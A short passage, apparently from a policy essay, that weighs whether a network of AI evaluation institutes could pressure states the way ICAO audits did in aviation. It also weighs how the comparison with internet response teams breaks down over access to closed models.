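A network of AI institutes could also put pressure on states without imposing penalties itself. In aviation, ICAO wrote the standards and did the audits, but Japan and the United States imposed the restrictions on Thailand. AI institutes could similarly publish a finding and leave each government to decide whether to restrict imports. This would not ensure that every country acted together on a dangerous model, and smaller countries might not dare to act alone.

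The internet comparison is weakest on access. A university's response team in 1990 could examine the university's own computers, and it benefited from telling others what it found. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated and includes controlled access to models among his requirements. But joining a network would not give an evaluation institute in Nairobi that access. For a closed American model, it would need the developer's agreement and, after the events of 2026, probably the US government's consent.
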